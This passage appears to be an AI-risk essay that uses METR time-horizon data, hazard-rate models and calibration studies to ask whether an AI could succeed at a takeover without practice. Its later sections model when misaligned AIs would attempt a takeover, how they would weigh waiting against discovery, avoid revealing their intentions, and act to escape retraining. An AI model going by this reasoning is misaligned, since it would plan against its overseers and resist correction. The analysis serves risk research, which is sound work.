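For an 80% success rate, ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5) is 0.322, and 0.322 × 27 hours is about 8.7 hours. For 99%, the ratio is 0.0145, which gives 23 minutes. So an agent that completes half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours, or more than three working days, could be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than half an hour.

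A 270-hour project, nearly seven weeks of full-time work, is ten half-lives long, so the agent would complete it only about once in a thousand attempts.

These gaps would close quickly if progress continued at the same rate. Reaching 99% success on 27-hour tasks would require the 50% horizon to grow 69-fold, which would take about six doublings, or 22 months.

Ord attributes the pattern to long tasks having many steps, where failing any one step means failing the whole task, much as in He and colleagues' limit on compound failure. If that's right, the agents Ord studied seldom recovered from their mistakes.

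The rule predicts that a model's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, which fits some of METR's results better than others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was 59 minutes, so the rule predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15. For GPT-5 it predicts 44 minutes, and METR estimated 25. For Opus 4.6 it predicts more than four and a half hours, and METR estimated about one hour. The rule therefore seems to overestimate how reliable newer models are on short tasks.

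A task's difficulty depends on more than its length. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* points out that the model completed a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours, but about half of those lasting four to sixteen hours.

### Whether the danger passes

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task:

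S(t) = (1/2)^((t ÷ T)^k)

If *k* is 1, this is Ord's rule. If *k* is below 1, failure becomes less likely the further the agent gets, and if it is above 1, more likely. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he withdrew the constant rate.

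The choice of curve makes a great difference away from the 50% mark. The table applies both versions to a horizon of 27 hours.

| Failure rate | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance of completing a 270-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (*k* = 1) | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 0.1% |
| Falling (*k* = 0.6) | 4.1 hours | 84 seconds | 6% |

With a falling rate, the agent does much better on very long tasks and much worse on short ones. But the extreme values are too unreliable to take literally. Under the formula, with Hamilton's figure for people, a professional with a 27-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take one second. METR's curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's and, by Ord's account, gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

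The failure rate on these curves can also fall simply because they combine easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance in each hour of a hard one, and half its tasks are of each kind. In the first hour, 30% of its attempts fail. Of the attempts that last five hours, only 12% fail in the sixth, because nearly all the hard tasks have already failed, while the hourly risk in each kind of task has stayed the same.

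Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's can't distinguish this kind of mixture from a real fall within each task. Repeated attempts at the same task can help because they show how much the tasks differ. Zhao used them and found evidence against a falling rate for the five strongest models in METR's older data. In the newer data, the evidence depends on how METR obtained its human times, and it disappears for the strongest models when Zhao uses only tasks that people were timed completing. The analysis also relies on assumptions the data can't confirm, such as that a long task behaves like a short one that goes on for longer.

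If Zhao is right, an AI that had completed most of a takeover would have no general reason to expect the rest to be easier, and the hardest part might come last.

More controlled experiments mostly support steady decline. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured success over 10,664 runs at tasks of increasing length. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success was best described as falling by a constant proportion with each added unit of length, as in Ord's original rule. In the others, success dropped suddenly, and strong models stayed nearly perfect until the task reached a critical length. A sudden drop is more dangerous for an agent about to try a longer task than it has ever done, because it cannot predict the drop from its record on shorter tasks.

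### Bad luck or the wrong task

An agent with a 50% success rate may have an even chance at every task, or it may always succeed at half the tasks and always fail at the other half. METR found that GPT-5 fell between these extremes on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time at about a third of them, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

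METR typically runs each model eight times on each of about 230 tasks, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), so there is plenty of data on whether a model's results vary between attempts at the same task. Zhao reports an analysis in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the outcomes had been independent.

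Another analysis that Zhao cites estimated how long a task can be if the agent must have at least a 50% chance of succeeding on four consecutive attempts. That horizon was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one. Under Ord's rule with equally hard tasks, it would be four times shorter, because four attempts give the agent four times as many chances to fail. We would expect the smaller reduction if failures cluster in particular tasks.

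If an AI can reliably carry out a certain kind of plan, it doesn't need a second try. If it always fails at that kind of plan, a thousand similar tries wouldn't help, even if they were spread across a thousand copies. The lack of a practice run therefore deprives the AI of information more than skill. After one failed rehearsal, it would know to abandon the plan, but without one, it has to judge before trying the plan whether it can carry it out.

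### Messier work

METR's scores also come from unusually tidy tasks. Ord notes that the tasks in METR's original study could all be scored automatically, involved no other agents and had loose resource limits. In METR's follow-up work, agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole than when it ran automatic tests.

The November 2026 update added tasks that depend more on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute expects of its employees.

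In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares benchmark scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work, and argues that the gap is enormous. Naam's figures imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are 33 and 41 times shorter than the same models' benchmark scores suggest.

An 80% horizon is a harsh measure for real work, though. If a quarter of the requests at every length were impossible or too vague to satisfy, even a flawless agent would never reach 80%. Naam's comparison is better evidence that benchmark horizons don't carry over directly to ordinary work than it is of the gap's exact size. A takeover would presumably be among the messier tasks, since it would involve other agents and nobody could write a test for it beforehand.

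### Mistakes an agent can repair

Ord's rule treats every failure as final, but an agent that notices its mistakes can correct some of them. Suppose a plan has *n* steps, the agent makes a mistake at each with probability *e*, and it notices and repairs a share *r* of its mistakes before they do any harm. Its chance of success is:

(1 − e × (1 − r))^n

Suppose a task has 100 steps, an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each, and any unrepaired mistake makes the task fail. An agent that repairs nothing succeeds 37% of the time, and one that repairs nine mistakes out of ten succeeds 90% of the time. Making a tenth as many mistakes would have the same effect, but repair may be easier to learn, because a mistake often leaves visible signs, such as a program that crashes.

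In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would give them about 6% at 12 hours, but they managed over 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting their earlier errors. Another possible explanation he gives is that the figures mix people of different ability, and the better ones account for most of the success at long tasks.

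Once an agent is good at repair, its chances depend mainly on the mistakes it can't repair. Suppose five of the 100 steps allow no correction. If the agent has a 1% chance of error at each of those too, it still succeeds 86% of the time. If they are unfamiliar and the chance of error at each is 10%, it succeeds 54% of the time, and getting the other 95 steps all right would raise that only to 59%.

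In a takeover, the clearest example of an irreparable mistake is one that reveals the AI's intentions. Once people have caught an AI working against them, nobody can restore their earlier opinion of it the way a programmer can restore an earlier version of a file. A mistake that ended the AI's access to the computers it ran on would be just as permanent, like the software update that ended contact with Viking 1.

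Other mistakes are reversible in principle, but the AI might notice them too late. For example, it might learn that it had misjudged how a government would respond only when the government responded. Becoming much better at fixing its own software would therefore help an AI less in a takeover than in programming. It would help most with the parts of a plan that happen in private, where lack of practice already matters least.

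### Whether models know when they will succeed

An AI that could tell a good plan from a bad one in advance would need less practice, because it could reject the bad ones. This depends partly on calibration, the match between how confident the AI is and how often it is right. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives many tasks an 80% chance of success sees about 80% of them succeed.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut asked models to predict whether they would succeed at programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most could still predict better than chance which tasks they would complete. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Anthropic's Claude models improved from one generation to the next. On tasks with many steps, several of the leading models became more overconfident as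 they went along.

In another part of the study, models had to decide whether to accept work when failure was costly. Some became less overconfident after failing a few times and chose much better, while others didn't learn. The models' choices were roughly sensible given how likely they thought they were to succeed, but they chose badly because they were too optimistic about their chances.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, a 2026 study by Jean Kaddour and colleagues, asked AI agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after software tasks. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time put their chances at 77%. Agents tended to distinguish successes from failures slightly better before they started than when they reviewed their finished work, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs gave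 the best calibration.

Today's agents would be poor judges of a plan they had never tried, but they might improve. Developers have commercial reasons to want agents that ask for help when they need it, and they can train for calibration wherever they can score the outcome. Training can also worsen calibration. In OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 0.7 percentage points after pre-training and 7.4 points after post-training.

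Calibration alone would not be enough for a takeover plan, which would require a confident judgment about one case. An agent that completed half its tasks and gave each one a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not know which tasks to avoid.

Such confidence is hard to justify without a track record. To be 95% sure from experience alone that a method fails less than 1% of the time, you need about 300 successes in a row. Without them, you have to rely on judgment, and well-informed people can judge the same risk very differently. When the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100 per flight and managers at around 1 in 100,000. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions.

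An AI could record how well it predicts its success at other unfamiliar projects. If it had been right about hundreds of them, it would have some reason to trust its judgment about the next. That reason would be weaker if the next project, unlike all the others, had the whole of humanity as an opponent.

### The most optimistic AI goes first

If many AIs each judged for themselves when to act, their average judgment would matter less than the worst one. titotal illustrates this with a model in which a thousand AIs are secretly planning a takeover, and each estimates how many years of preparation it needs for an 80% chance of success. The estimates average 10 years, which is the correct figure, with a standard deviation of 2, so about two-thirds lie between 8 and 12. Each AI acts once it has prepared for as long as it estimated it needed.

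The first attempt comes when the AI with the lowest estimate acts. If F(t) is the share of estimates that fall below *t* years, the chance that all *N* AIs are still waiting at time *t* is:

(1 − F(t))^N

Only about one estimate in 1,450 falls below 3.6 years, so a single AI would very rarely be so wrong. Among 1,000 AIs, the chance that none is so wrong is (1 − 1/1,450)^1,000, or about 50%. On average, the lowest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, which here is 10 − 3.24 × 2 ≈ 3.5 years. The lowest of ten draws averages 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of three averages 0.85.

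| Number of AIs | Average time of the first attempt | Chance that the first attempt comes at 10 years or later | Chance that it comes at least 4 years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 years | practically zero | practically 100% |
| 10 | 6.9 years | 0.1% | 21% |
| 3 | 8.3 years | 12.5% | 7% |

In titotal's simulations, the most common time for the first attempt was about 3.8 years with a thousand AIs and 7.5 years with ten. An AI that acted after less than four years of a ten-year preparation would probably fail, though it would have some chance of success, and the model doesn't cover how that chance rises over time. titotal adds that some of the other AIs might then rush their own attempts because they would expect a crackdown.

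AIs won't all appear at once, so titotal also simulated releasing them over five years. As the models improved, the preparation they actually needed fell from 10 years to 1, and their estimates of it became more accurate. The median first attempt came after 1.7 years, from an early model that acted 7.6 years too soon. Better models acted first only when a takeover was initially so difficult that even the foolish AIs expected to wait for decades. They did so with a true starting requirement of 100 years, but with 70 years an early model still acted before they could.

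### Copies that make the same mistake

The model assumes that the thousand AIs make independent errors. In practice, a few companies produce the leading AIs, and copies of one AI would probably share errors in their estimates, as they would in their plans.

Suppose that 90% of the variance in the estimates comes from an error that all the AIs share. Each estimate is as unreliable as before, but the estimates are now closer together, so the average time of the first attempt rises from 3.5 years to about 8. If the AIs were identical, a thousand of them would behave like one, acting at 10 years on average and too early half the time.

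Shared errors therefore make a very early, hopeless attempt less likely, and people would lose the warning it might have given them. But they don't improve the AIs' judgment. If all the copies overestimate their chances, none can correct the others, and they all fail together.

titotal counts successive versions of a model as separate AIs, which is reasonable if each version has had different training. Even so, the number of independent judgments in the world is probably closer to ten than to a thousand. On the table's figures, the first attempt would still nearly always be early, though often only by a few years.

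### Whether a cautious AI would wait

An AI that knew about this problem could allow for it, for example by adding several years to its estimate or holding back until it was almost certain of winning. titotal accepts that some AIs would do this but sees no reason to think that all of them would, and one that didn't would be enough for a premature attempt.

An AI that waits also risks losing its opportunity. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that people will replace it or discover its plans. If another year of preparation would raise its chance of success from 40% to 50%, it should wait, since its overall chance would be 0.9 × 50%, or 45%, which is still above 40%. If another year would raise its chance only from 80% to 85%, it should act now, since waiting would reduce its overall chance to 0.9 × 85%, or 76.5%. So even an AI with perfect judgment would not usually wait for a 99% chance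 of success. It would act once the risk of waiting another year outweighed the gain from preparing.

Whether an AI should attempt a takeover depends on what it would have otherwise. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI and a failed one is worth zero. If the AI expects *S* from never trying, an attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above *S*%. An AI that could get most of what it wanted by working with people might put *S* at 90, so it would need a chance above 90%. It could hardly ever justify such confidence without practice, and if it knew its own limits, the lack of practice would deter it.

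The same lack of practice would do little to deter an AI that had almost nothing to lose. If it expected its developers to retrain it next month with different aims, it might put *S* at 2, and even a 5% chance of success would be enough for it to try. titotal similarly argues that weaker AIs may be the most desperate, because they know better ones will soon replace them.

Being unable to practise also wouldn't deter an AI that overestimated its chances. An agent as overconfident as the worst in Kaddour's study would believe it had a 77% chance of success when its real chance was 22%. If *S* is 50, it ought to leave things as they are, but it will go ahead. Practice would have corrected its belief as well as improved its skill, so an AI that can't practise is more likely both to fail and to try when it shouldn't. The no-practice objection is therefore a better reason to expect an early attempt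 to fail than to expect no AI to make one.
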